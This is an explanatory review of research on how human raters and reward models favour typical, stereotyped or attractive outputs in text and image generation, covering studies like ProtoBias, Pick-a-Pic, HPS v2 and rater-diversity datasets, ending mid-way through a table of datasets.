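Reddit users don't seem to reward predictability. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other. It used DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on 147 million Reddit conversations, to measure how predictable each reply was. The more predictable reply had the better vote score in 48.8% of pairs and more direct replies in 51.3%. With 5,000 test pairs for each comparison, neither figure is distinguishable from 50%.

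Votes were partly predictable. A model that Gao and colleagues trained on this feedback identified the reply with the better vote score 68.3% of the time. Words such as "lol", "awesome" and "nice" were associated with fewer votes and replies. How well a model could guess the original comment from the reply also helped to predict votes. This measure, which favours replies specific to the conversation, picked the reply with the better vote score in 56.0% of pairs.

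Several things could explain the difference from HelpSteer. People voting on Reddit may want to be amused or surprised, while HelpSteer's raters were scoring helpfulness. People also wrote the Reddit replies, so an unusual reply was less likely to be a sampling error. If predictability matters mainly because it goes with coherence, it should matter less when nearly all the texts are coherent. DialoGPT was a small model, and a better measure of predictability might have revealed a weak preference.

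Gao and colleagues also asked five people to read each of about 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and choose the one they would rather send or receive. The preferred reply was the more predictable one 53.9% of the time, with a standard error of 3.3 points. This result is compatible both with no preference for predictable replies and with the rates Zhang and colleagues found.

Text can also be too predictable. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes a text generator that had the second-best perplexity score on one benchmark but ranked last when a large language model compared samples for quality. That model's rankings correlated at 0.67 with those of nine human evaluators across a set of generators, so they are reasonable but imperfect evidence of what people would think. Using a single weight α means assuming that more predictability is always better, all else being equal, but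 the benefit may stop or reverse once text becomes dull or repetitive.

### Model judges in place of raters

Developers often save money by having a language model compare outputs, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. If such judges favour predictable text more than people do, replacing human raters with them would worsen typicality bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 paper by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges gave low-perplexity (more predictable) text higher scores than human raters did.

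In their own main experiment, the researchers tested whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. They studied successive versions of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through fine-tuning on sample answers to preference training. Seven versions wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. To avoid having a model assess its own style, the researchers measured each story's predictability with the other family's base model. Stories from the trained versions were less surprising per token than stories from their family's base model, by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr.

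Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. The researchers recorded its probability of choosing each story as the better one, averaged over both orders of presentation, and estimated how this probability changed with predictability when length was held constant. For the OLMo-2 base model, the probability of choosing a story rose by about 6 percentage points for each nat of predictability it had over its rival. After training, the increase was between 5 and 7 points. Zephyr's estimates suggested a preference for less predictable stories at every stage, but they were too uncertain to rule out no preference.

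Training made the writing clearly more predictable but barely changed the models' preferences as judges. The best estimates put any increase in preference for the more predictable story below one percentage point. The data are also consistent with an increase of up to 2.7 points for an average pair, or about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues' α of 0.57 to 0.65 is equivalent to roughly 14 to 16 points per nat when two answers are otherwise evenly matched. The comparison is loose because HelpSteer's raters scored helpfulness in general tasks, while these models judged very short stories.

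The experiment is weaker evidence of how much the judges favoured predictable text in the first place. Every pair combined stories from different stages of training, and those from later stages were usually more predictable. When the researchers adjusted for stage, some of the estimates changed sign. The models in both families were also small, at 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that developers can now use as judges.

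The wording of the question had a larger effect. As a check, the researchers paired stories with scrambled copies. When asked which was better, every model version chose the intact story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, every trained version failed the check, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. A developer who tried to counter typicality bias by asking such a judge for creativity might therefore reward incoherent text.

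### Ratings without a settled preference

A rater may have no real preference between two equally good answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not express a genuine preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

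The researchers tested the idea on two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by finding very similar items that the same person had rated more than once on a 100-point scale. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of such pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater three times saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, the researchers classified 25 as ratings with no underlying preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

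Those proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that most ratings are meaningless. Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies, although Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Choosing between two answers side by side may also be easier than scoring one answer on a 100-point scale.

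If raters without a preference choose at random, they make typicality bias look weaker than it is. For example, if 20% of choices were random and raters chose the more typical answer in 60% of the rest, the overall rate would be 58%. Random choices would also weaken the signal that a reward model learns from, but they would not push the model towards typical answers.

Raters who form a preference on the spot could have a different effect, because they may base it on which answer is easier to read. Typicality bias would then be strongest for requests such as "write a poem", where many answers are equally good. Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure predictability, which would be needed to test this, but they argue that inconsistency can be systematic. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, and removing them reversed the majority verdict for 18.6%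 of prompts. The scale could explain part of that pattern, since a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

A preference for typical text would reduce variety most in creative writing, where ratings can also be least reliable. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement between raters is near chance, a majority vote reflects which people happened to take part. Researchers could test whether typicality guides such votes by showing the same raters the same pairs of texts some weeks later, in the opposite order. Raters with a typicality bias would tend to choose the more predictable text both times, while those who were guessing would often switch.

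## What image raters reward and what reward models learn from them

A picture of a bird has to show a particular bird, so image ratings are a more direct guide to which members of a category people favour than preferences for predictable wording are. The most informative studies used pictures of people. When asked to choose a picture to represent an occupation, participants favoured those that fit its stereotype. They favoured attractive faces even when asked only about image quality. Reward models also give attractive faces high scores, and probably learned this from raters. They give typical images high scores too, but so do similar models not trained on raters' choices.

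### Pictures that fit a stereotype

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) studied this preference in image search, before image generators became common, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They collected Google's image results for 45 occupations and arranged them in sets of eight with varying numbers of men and women. Participants in the United States saw one set for an occupation, chose the picture they would use to illustrate that occupation in a business presentation, and rated how well the whole set matched the search term.

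Participants were more likely to choose a picture when its subject had the occupation's majority gender (p = 0.025, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 2.5% of such studies). In the fitted model, the odds of choosing a picture were about 60% higher when 75% of the occupation's workers shared the subject's gender than when 25% did. Participants also gave better ratings to sets with more men for male-dominated occupations and to sets with more women for female-dominated ones (p = 0.002). Neither gender had an advantage overall.

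Pictures that go against a stereotype can also differ in other ways. Many of the female construction workers in the search results were sexualized caricatures, and people rated pictures of an occupation's minority gender as slightly less professional and competent. Kay and colleagues therefore had other people rate each picture on eight qualities, including competence, attractiveness and weirdness. The preference for the majority gender remained after adjusting for these ratings. The adjustment may have hidden part of the preference if the stereotype itself made people think a male nurse looked less competent.

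However, the task's design favoured typical pictures, because choosing a picture to represent an occupation is close to rating typicality, as Rosch's students did. A participant who chose a woman to represent nurses may have been doing the task well. The result applies to image raters only if they read the prompt "a nurse" as a request for a representative nurse, which is plausible but not certain.

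Images can also change what people consider typical. In a separate study, Kay and colleagues asked participants what share of an occupation's workers were women, then asked again two weeks later, just after showing them a manipulated set of pictures. The first estimates were close to official figures. The pictures accounted for about 7% of the second estimate on average, though the researchers did not test whether this shift lasted.

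Interviews about generated images suggest that people can find a stereotyped picture fitting without preferring it. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 short prompts on three image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.1, then used GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts to reduce stereotypes. For example, "a Bangladeshi person" became a confident, smartly dressed person in a city. Seventeen people described what they expected from several of the original prompts and then saw the images. They often found the stereotyped details more recognizable and better suited to the prompt. One said a beard and certain clothes would be enough for her to accept a picture as showing a Bangladeshi person.

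The same people then made 153 direct comparisons between original and rewritten sets. They preferred the less stereotyped set in 47% of comparisons and the original in 43%, and had no clear preference in the other 10%. Excluding the undecided cases, they chose the less stereotyped set 52% of the time, with a margin of error of more than eight percentage points, so the results are compatible with a modest preference in either direction.

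Rewriting the prompts also changed much more than how typical the people looked. The new images often showed groups instead of one person, and some no longer matched the prompt well. Participants sometimes chose images they found more pleasing or relatable even when they were less accurate, so they may have judged typicality in the first task and how much they liked the images in the second.

### Attractive faces among real photographs

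A person's looks can affect raters' judgements even when the question is about the picture and not the person in it. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) told 47 participants that every face they would see was AI-generated. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, but two faces in each set were real photographs. Some participants were asked to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". They also rated how attractive, familiar and trustworthy each face was on a scale from 0 to 100.

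The main analysis used only the two photographs in each set, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph of the person they found more attractive, whether they were ranking by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006) or by fidelity (p = 0.0018), but the effect was weaker for fidelity (p = 0.028). Mannering and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to believe that a face was real if they found it attractive. Raters may therefore mistake an attractive face for a better image.

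The photographs could still have differed in lighting or sharpness, which might make both the face look more attractive and the image look better. None was labelled "blurry" in the dataset, but that is a coarse check. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly could have led them to rate it as more attractive.

Faces that participants rated as more familiar did not rank significantly higher. This is weak evidence against the idea that raters favour typical faces because they look familiar. The photographs came from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, so participants could have found a face familiar because they recognised the celebrity. A study of 47 people could also have missed a small effect, and participants did not rate how typical the faces were.

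Preferring attractive faces is only loosely related to preferring typical ones, because the most attractive faces are not the most average. Raters who reward attractiveness would push a model towards an ideal face rather than an average one.

Leaderboards for image generators depend on choices like these. On LMArena, a public website, visitors compare images from two models, and the results determine each model's Elo rating. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, in which a lead of d points corresponds to a winning probability of

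1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Mannering and colleagues simulated 10,000 leaderboard runs from their participants' rankings. In each set of four faces, they matched the less attractive real face against the more attractive generated one. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When they instead matched the more attractive real face against the less attractive generated one, the real faces led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning just under 52%.

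The average gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first simulation and 10 in the second, so the two are not symmetrical. Real leaderboards also do not match faces this way. The simulations show that attractiveness could decide a ranking, but they do not estimate how much it distorts any existing one.

### What the datasets asked raters to do

Much of the preference data used in research on image generators comes from three public datasets, whose raters had different instructions. The table quotes phrases as reproduced by Mannering and colleagues.

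| Dataset | Who judged | What they judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web app, for their own prompts | The image they "personally prefer", or a tie | 583,747 training examples |
| HPD v2 | 50 contractors and 7 quality checkers | A ranking based on "personal aesthetic appeal", match with the prompt and image quality | 798,090 choices |
| ImageRewardDB | Annotators recruited through a data company | Scores for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then a ranking | 136,892 pairs |

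The Pick-a-Pic question leaves the most room for personal taste. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pick-a-Pic* that people who wrote a prompt themselves know what they wanted, while a paid rater can only guess. Friends and colleagues of the researchers scored 68.0% when predicting users' choices, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. A choice in Pick-a-Pic may therefore reflect something the user wanted but left out of the prompt. If most people who type "a bird" have a songbird in mind, choosing the songbird is accurate feedback about what they wanted.

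The app also shows the same person several images for one prompt. After each choice between two images, the app replaces the rejected one and keeps the chosen one on screen. Repetition could therefore affect these choices more than in most rating tasks.

The contractors for HPD v2 had to balance several aims, including a good match with the prompt and visual attractiveness, which Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Human Preference Score v2* can conflict. Many of the prompts came from users of an image generator, and the researchers had ChatGPT remove contradictory or fashionable style words. One long prompt that named two painters as well as high fantasy and Renaissance oil painting became a single sentence asking for a regal depiction of the goddess Isis. The shorter prompt is easier to judge images against, but it specifies less, so raters have to rely more on their own idea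 of how Isis should look.

Raters in HPD v2 agreed most when one image was clearly better. They made the same choice in 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but in only 65% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. A preference for typical or attractive images could most easily decide close comparisons like the second. But the 65% agreement could also come from a shared preference for something else, such as brighter colours.

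ImageRewardDB relies least on annotators' taste. *ImageReward* (2023) reports that annotators scored each image for its match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images, and had written rules for cases where these aims conflicted. Mannering and colleagues suggest that the scoring may make annotators concentrate on quality and look at each image for longer. In their study, participants who took more time showed less bias towards attractive faces, though the relationship was not statistically significant.

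### Typical images with a mistake in them

PickScore and HPS v2, the reward models trained on Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, both began as versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP converts the text and the image into separate lists of numbers, then scores how closely the two lists agree. For PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues kept this design and adjusted the model until differences in score predicted users' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. They noticed that PickScore often selected more pleasing images than CLIP did, though these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

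A reward model built this way could score typical images highly because of raters' choices or because of what CLIP had already learned from captions. ProtoBias, Roy and colleagues' test for prototypicality bias, helps to separate these two causes. It contains 45,400 pairs of images, each with a prompt that names only a broad category, such as "bird", and one easily checked detail, such as the number of pebbles. Only the image of the less typical member of the category matches this detail.

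Six annotators judged 900 of these pairs. They were told to consider only how well each image matched the prompt, and not to favour an image for being common, realistic, attractive or typical. The table shows how often a majority of the annotators and several automatic measures chose the correct image. In the pairs that show people, "typical" means fitting a social stereotype, such as one that links wealth with a particular nationality.

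| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPS v2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| CLIPScore (no preference training) | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

The annotators' results do not rule out typicality bias. They show that people can usually spot the mistake when told to look for it, but the same people might still prefer a robin when both images are correct. The experiment also did not test people given ordinary preference instructions, who might have made the same mistakes as PickScore.

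The automatic measures' results below 50% matter most, because a measure that did not detect the misplaced tree stump and did not otherwise favour either image would choose correctly about half the time. CLIPScore chose the wrong animal in 75% of pairs, so something about the typical images raised their scores. Image quality is an unlikely explanation, because two automatic quality measures gave almost identical averages for the correct and wrong images. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it scored each image separately on a four-point scale and Roy and colleagues counted ties as errors, so some of its failures may have been ties.

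CLIPScore uses CLIP without training on preferences, yet it was at least as biased as PickScore for animals and people and about equally biased for objects. The bias therefore need not come from raters. Training on their choices may even have reduced it slightly, but with 300 pairs in each domain, most of the differences between PickScore and CLIPScore are too small to be sure. The comparison is also imperfect because Roy and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP than the one PickScore was trained from.

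CLIP may have acquired the bias from its training captions. People may well call a robin a bird when they post a photograph of one, but they will probably call a penguin a penguin. A model trained on such captions would score robins as a better match for the word "bird" than penguins, even though both are birds. It would have learned typicality in Rosch's sense without anyone saying which picture they preferred.

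### Why the face audit points to raters

Mannering and colleagues tested reward models with faces and reached a different result. They took 100 celebrity portraits and used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, such as pale skin, bushy eyebrows or attractiveness. Making four edits for each of 40 attributes produced 16,000 images. They scored every image against the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the score was related to the strength of the edit.

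Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for four models trained on preferences: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. CLIP's five strongest correlations did not include attractiveness but did include heavy makeup and lipstick, both of which went with lower scores. CLIP's correlation with attractiveness could still have been almost as large as its fifth-strongest, which was 0.27 in size and not much smaller than ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness.

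A second comparison model, the LAION aesthetics predictor, also showed no clear link with attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues treat it as free of human preferences, but Wu and colleagues point out that its training data included people's ratings of photographs and generated images. If so, training on people's ratings does not always produce a strong preference for attractive faces, and CLIP is the better comparison.

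An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make it younger or remove flaws from the image. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test with HPSv3 on unedited photographs. In two datasets, scores correlated at 0.35 with people's judgements of attractiveness, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation in scores. Among CelebA-HQ's labelled attributes, attractiveness also best predicted the scores.

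In one pair of images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) produced an attractive face with misshapen irises and odd teeth, while GPT-Image-2 (2026) produced an unattractive version of the same face without obvious faults. PickScore, HPSv2.1, MPS and ImageReward all scored the older model's image higher. PickScore scored it 0.49 higher, which corresponds to a prediction that about 62% of people would choose it.

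The two audits point to different origins because they tested different properties. CLIP had already learned which animals go with the word "animal", which was enough to raise the scores of typical ones. The caption "a photo of a face" fits plain and beautiful faces equally well, so training on captions is less likely to make a model favour beautiful ones. Raters who compare two faces can judge which is more attractive, information that captions mostly lack. A reward model could therefore get its preference for robins from captions and its preference for attractive faces from raters.

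The kind of mistake also matters, because ProtoBias requires a model to detect a small error in number, colour or position, while the face audit contained no such errors. A model that misses the error may instead choose by how well the animal fits the word. Running both tests on one model before and after preference training would separate these explanations better than comparing different models.

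When Mannering and colleagues used a language model to add a description of each face to the caption, the correlation between score and attractiveness usually fell, and for ImageReward it disappeared. With a detailed caption, the score can also depend on how well the face matches the description. Preferences among faces may therefore matter most for short requests, which leave most of the picture unspecified.

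### Requests for unattractive images

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models penalize images most people would dislike, even when the prompt asks for them. The researchers had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs to request qualities that raters normally mark down, such as poor lighting or little detail. Ten image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption.

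The reward models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. The researchers used a large vision-language model to judge which picture fitted better, and its judgements agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). HPSv3 gave the better-fitting picture the higher score only 38% of the time. The figure was 57% for HPSv2.1, 71% for MPS, 76% for ImageReward, 84% for the original HPS and 85% for PickScore. CLIP and BLIP, which both match images with text and had no preference training, did better than all of these, at 91% and 97%.

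These results strengthen the case that some biases come from preference training. CLIP could identify a deliberately ugly picture as the right one, so the captions were not too difficult for a model of its type. But preference training does not always have a large effect. HPSv3 did worse than chance, while PickScore was only six points less accurate than CLIP.

The selection of ratings may explain some of the difference. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's developers accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This reduces noise in the data but removes pairs in which a minority might have preferred the stranger image. The explanation is untested, since HPSv3 also uses a different underlying model from earlier versions.

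PickScore scored 85% here but 31 to 34% in ProtoBias. The rewritten captions explicitly specified the unusual qualities, and the pictures often differed in several of them. In ProtoBias, the prompt was only "a bird", so nothing in it favoured the penguin, and the mistake in the other picture was small. PickScore may favour the unusual option when the prompt clearly requests it, but the typical one when the prompt leaves the choice open.

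Guo and colleagues also tested emotions by generating happy faces and editing them to look angry, fearful or sad, trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 gave the matching face the higher score in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases. This test varied one quality at a time, so it is better evidence of a specific bias than the test with several requested flaws.

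Real photographs and paintings also received low scores. The researchers selected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain, and generated a clean image of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean images 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the effect. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. The paintings' average would have placed them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators, but the comparison is loose because the generators worked from different prompts.

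HPSv3 is meant to predict what most people like, and most people may well prefer clean images, so low scores for blurred or gloomy pictures are not necessarily errors. Guo and colleagues accept this, but they object to putting majority taste ahead of what a user has asked for. Their results concern how polished or cheerful a picture looks, which is separate from how typical its subject is. A blurred robin is still a typical bird, and a reward model that penalized blur would not necessarily penalize pictures of less typical birds, such as penguins.

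### Changing the instructions or the scores

The easiest fix is to ask raters a different question. In the face study, asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference appeared to weaken the effect of attractiveness but not remove it. In the leaderboard simulation, the attractive generated faces led by about 117 points when participants had ranked by fidelity and by 131 when they had ranked by aesthetic preference. These leads correspond to win probabilities of 66% and 68%, so the change in wording made little practical difference to that comparison.

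ImageReward's results are consistent with a larger benefit from careful instructions. Its raters' instructions mentioned taste least, and its scores had the weakest link with attractiveness among the preference-trained models. It also had the best ProtoBias results of the three in Roy and colleagues' comparison. But two other differences could also explain these results. ImageReward started from BLIP, while PickScore and HPS v2 started from CLIP, and its raters scored each image before ranking. ImageReward also gave low scores to some deliberately unattractive images, which suggests that careful instructions do not remove every bias.

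Allowing ties could also help. Kirstain and colleagues tried several formats and found that users agreed more and stayed more engaged when they compared two images and could call a tie. PickScore's training treats a tie as half a vote for each image, so the loss for that pair is lowest when both images have the same score. If a rater found a robin and a penguin equally good and said so, the label would train the model to score them equally. Without that option, a slight preference for the robin, or a guess, becomes a full vote. Allowing ties would not change the vote of a rater who really thinks the robin is the better picture.

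Developers can also adjust the scores afterwards. Mannering and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how attractive people would find a face, and used its prediction A to correct the original score S:

corrected score = S + β₀A + β₁.

The researchers chose the two β values to make the corrected score carry as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. If attractive faces had scored too high, β₀ would be negative and the correction would lower their scores. They fitted the correction on 1,000 generated images and tested it on 9,000 more.

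For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09, so the share of variation in scores that attractiveness accounted for fell from about 11% to less than 1%. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before and from −0.01 to 0.11 afterwards.

A low correlation does not show that the corrected scores are better measures of quality. If a generator's attractive faces also contain fewer mistakes, the correction will remove some of the credit they deserve for that. The correction would also be wrong for prompts that ask for an attractive face, as Mannering and colleagues recognize. The predictor itself makes errors, and it agrees with the attractiveness labels on 81% of test photographs. A similar correction for typicality would need a predictor of how typical each image is, and what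 counts as typical would vary by category.

Roy and colleagues instead trained a new scoring model, ProtoScore, on about 12,000 of their pairs to score the correct image above the typical but wrong one. On new pairs, it chose the correct image 95% of the time for animals, 91% for people and 98% for objects, more often than the human majority did in every domain. However, its agreement with that majority was weak (kappa 0.18 to 0.23).

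Kappa is low partly because it discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when two judges both choose the correct image nearly every time. The published figures imply that, excluding ties, ProtoScore and the majority agreed on roughly 84 to 89% of pairs. But ProtoScore chose the image labelled correct in most of the pairs where the majority did not. Some of those labels may have been wrong or debatable, so scoring higher than people is not clearly an improvement.

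The correct image in each training pair was always the less typical one, so a model could also do well through a shortcut, preferring less typical subjects such as penguins without checking the rest of the image. A reward model that learned this would replace a bias towards typical images with a bias against them. ProtoScore seems to have learned more than the shortcut, because it also did well on Winoground, a test of matching images with captions that contain the same words in a different order. It met that test's strictest standard for 64% of examples, compared with 46% for VQAScore, the next best measure. VQAScore did better on another test, scoring 71% to ProtoScore's 68% when the measures were compared with human ratings of how well images matched their prompts. Training on pairs in which the typical image is correct about half the time would remove the shortcut.

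## Who the raters are and whose typical example counts

The participants in Rosch's studies agreed closely about which birds and furniture were typical, but they were all psychology students in the United States. Image raters may live on different continents, and a house that one of them recognizes at once may look unusual to another. The kind of house a reward model scores highly could then depend on whom the developer hired. Raters from different regions disagree about what is typical of a place, but people from the same group also disagree a great deal, so a more varied pool of raters does not guarantee more varied output.

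### Local and outside views of the same picture

Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared regions directly in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collecting more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The images showed six things found in all three regions: bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were photographs taken in those regions, and the rest came from two image generators prompted with either the object alone or the object and a region, such as "car in Africa". Each item had one annotator from each region, and 60 annotators remained after quality checks.

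For 15,300 sets of three images, raters said which images showed the object, which of two images looked more like a reference image, and which of the two was more appealing. For another 6,600 single images, they selected every region they thought had similar objects, then did the same for backgrounds. Selecting regions this way is close to judging how typical an image is of a region.

Raters were more likely to accept a real photograph as representative of a region if they lived there. Locals often accepted things with nothing distinctive about them, such as plain bags or cars on nondescript streets. With generated images, locals were more accepting in some cases and outsiders in others. Outsiders were often more willing than locals to accept stereotypes, such as simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, pasta in sauce for Europe, and rural scenes with basic infrastructure for Africa or Southeast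 Asia.

One possible explanation is that locals think of what is common in their region, while outsiders look for what sets it apart. A paved street with parked cars is common in African cities but could be almost anywhere, so it gives an outsider no reason to choose Africa. Asking raters where an object could be from may have drawn their attention to distinguishing features. A rater comparing two pictures for the prompt "a street in Nigeria" might rely less on those features.

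Local raters also used stereotypes. In a survey that 23 of the raters answered, people from all three regions mentioned stereotypes when explaining their choices. One rater in Southeast Asia looked for "classy or elegant" places when judging whether a scene was European, and one in Europe associated Africa with undeveloped houses. Some had looked up pictures on Google, so their answers partly reflected the search results.

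Raters from different regions agreed less about which image was more appealing than about which was more similar to the reference. They agreed most readily when one image was clearly of lower quality. Some preferred realistic objects, while others cared more about an attractive background, even an exaggerated one. But raters tended to find new, clean and colourful objects more appealing than rusty cars and dull pots. So even raters who disagree about what the average car in a region looks like could push a model towards the same ideal car.

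A majority vote can hide local knowledge. Raters in Southeast Asia said that some images generated for "storefront in Southeast Asia" did not show a storefront, while raters elsewhere said that they did. Each item had three raters, one from each region, so the two outsiders would have outvoted the local rater. Hall and colleagues advise against reducing such judgements to a majority label. However, with only one rater per region for each item, an apparent difference between regions could partly be a difference between individuals.

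Automatic scores can also favour the outsiders' view. When the researchers used CLIP to measure how well an image matched a region's name, generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia scored 2 to 5 points higher than generated images of Europe or real photographs. These higher-scoring images were often heavily stereotyped. PickScore and HPS v2 may have inherited a similar bias from CLIP.

### People who expected to see themselves

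The images most typical of a model's output may not be the ones people expect to see. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, in *I don’t see myself represented here at all* (2024), generated 50 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 for the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person". They asked 133 crowdworkers to choose 20 and arrange them in eight rows, from most to least like what the workers would expect. They also calculated each image's average similarity to the other 49.

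The image that participants most often placed in the top two rows ranked only 40th in similarity to the rest of the output, and the runner-up ranked 38th. The image that ranked third in similarity appeared in 74 arrangements, and in 55 of them it was in the bottom two rows. The differences in similarity were fairly small, with average scores from 0.67 to 0.83. Participants also disagreed with each other. Only 19 of the 133 (14%) placed the favourite in the top two rows, compared with about 6% if everyone had chosen at random.

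Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 14 users about images of people who shared their nationality or gender. A Canadian man of Asian descent did not identify with anyone in the images of Canadians. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh said of her group, "We're small but we're there." An Indian man from a city said that the rural appearance of the "person from India" made sense, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had still expected one or two images like himself.

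Chance alone could explain the absence of a very small group, but not of a large one. If a model showed groups in proportion to their numbers, a group making up 1% of a country would be missing from 50 images about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). About a third of Indians live in towns and cities, so 50 proportional images would almost certainly include some of them, which makes the Indian interviewee's expectation a modest one.

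Researchers who measure stereotypes also have to decide whose judgement to use. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) studied images of 135 nationalities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model released in 2022. In images of a given nationality, raters were about three times as likely to see an attribute stereotypically linked to it, such as a sombrero for Mexicans, as a randomly chosen one. The raters identified with various nationalities but all lived in the United States, so people in Bangladesh, for example, might disagree with them about which Bangladeshis look poor.

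Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) instead recruited three people from each of the ten countries in their *CultDiff* benchmark, described in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*. These raters compared generated images of their country's landmarks, clothing and food with three real photographs of the same thing. Images of South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and Mexico mostly ranked in the top half for overall similarity, while those of Azerbaijan and Ethiopia mostly ranked in the lower half. But China, which the researchers had classed as well represented, came last in all three categories for one generator, Stable Diffusion XL.

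Each country had three raters, so one unusually strict rater could lower its rank. The photographs came from Bing image searches, which may over-represent the best-known views of a landmark. Local raters can judge whether a generated dish looks right, but a high score does not show that a model depicts the variety of dishes people eat.

### Who rates for preference datasets

Much of the research on preference training relies on small pools of raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report that 115 people made the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and that 28 of those people made most of the comparisons. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of similar size, also had 28 raters. Divided equally among 28 people, HH-RLHF's comparisons would come to about 6,000 each. The public data do not identify who made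 each comparison, so researchers cannot tell whether a preference was common across the pool or came from a few prolific raters.

In 2022, OpenAI described the contractors who supplied training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. There were about 40, and 19 answered a demographic survey. Of those 19, roughly three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. Developers generally publish much less about the people who rate outputs for today's commercial models.

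Researchers designed four datasets to include a wider range of raters and record who they were. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people around the world talk to 21 language models and score the answers. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe. For the DIVE dataset, described in *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked people how harmful they found generated images. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment, the largest of the four, from comparisons of chatbot answers.

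| Dataset | Raters | Where they came from | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | English speakers born in 75 countries | 68,371 answers in 8,011 conversations |
| DICES-350 | 104 after quality checks | United States | The same 350 conversations |
| DIVE | 637 | 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity | 1,000 images with their prompts, 20 to 30 or more ratings each |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English |

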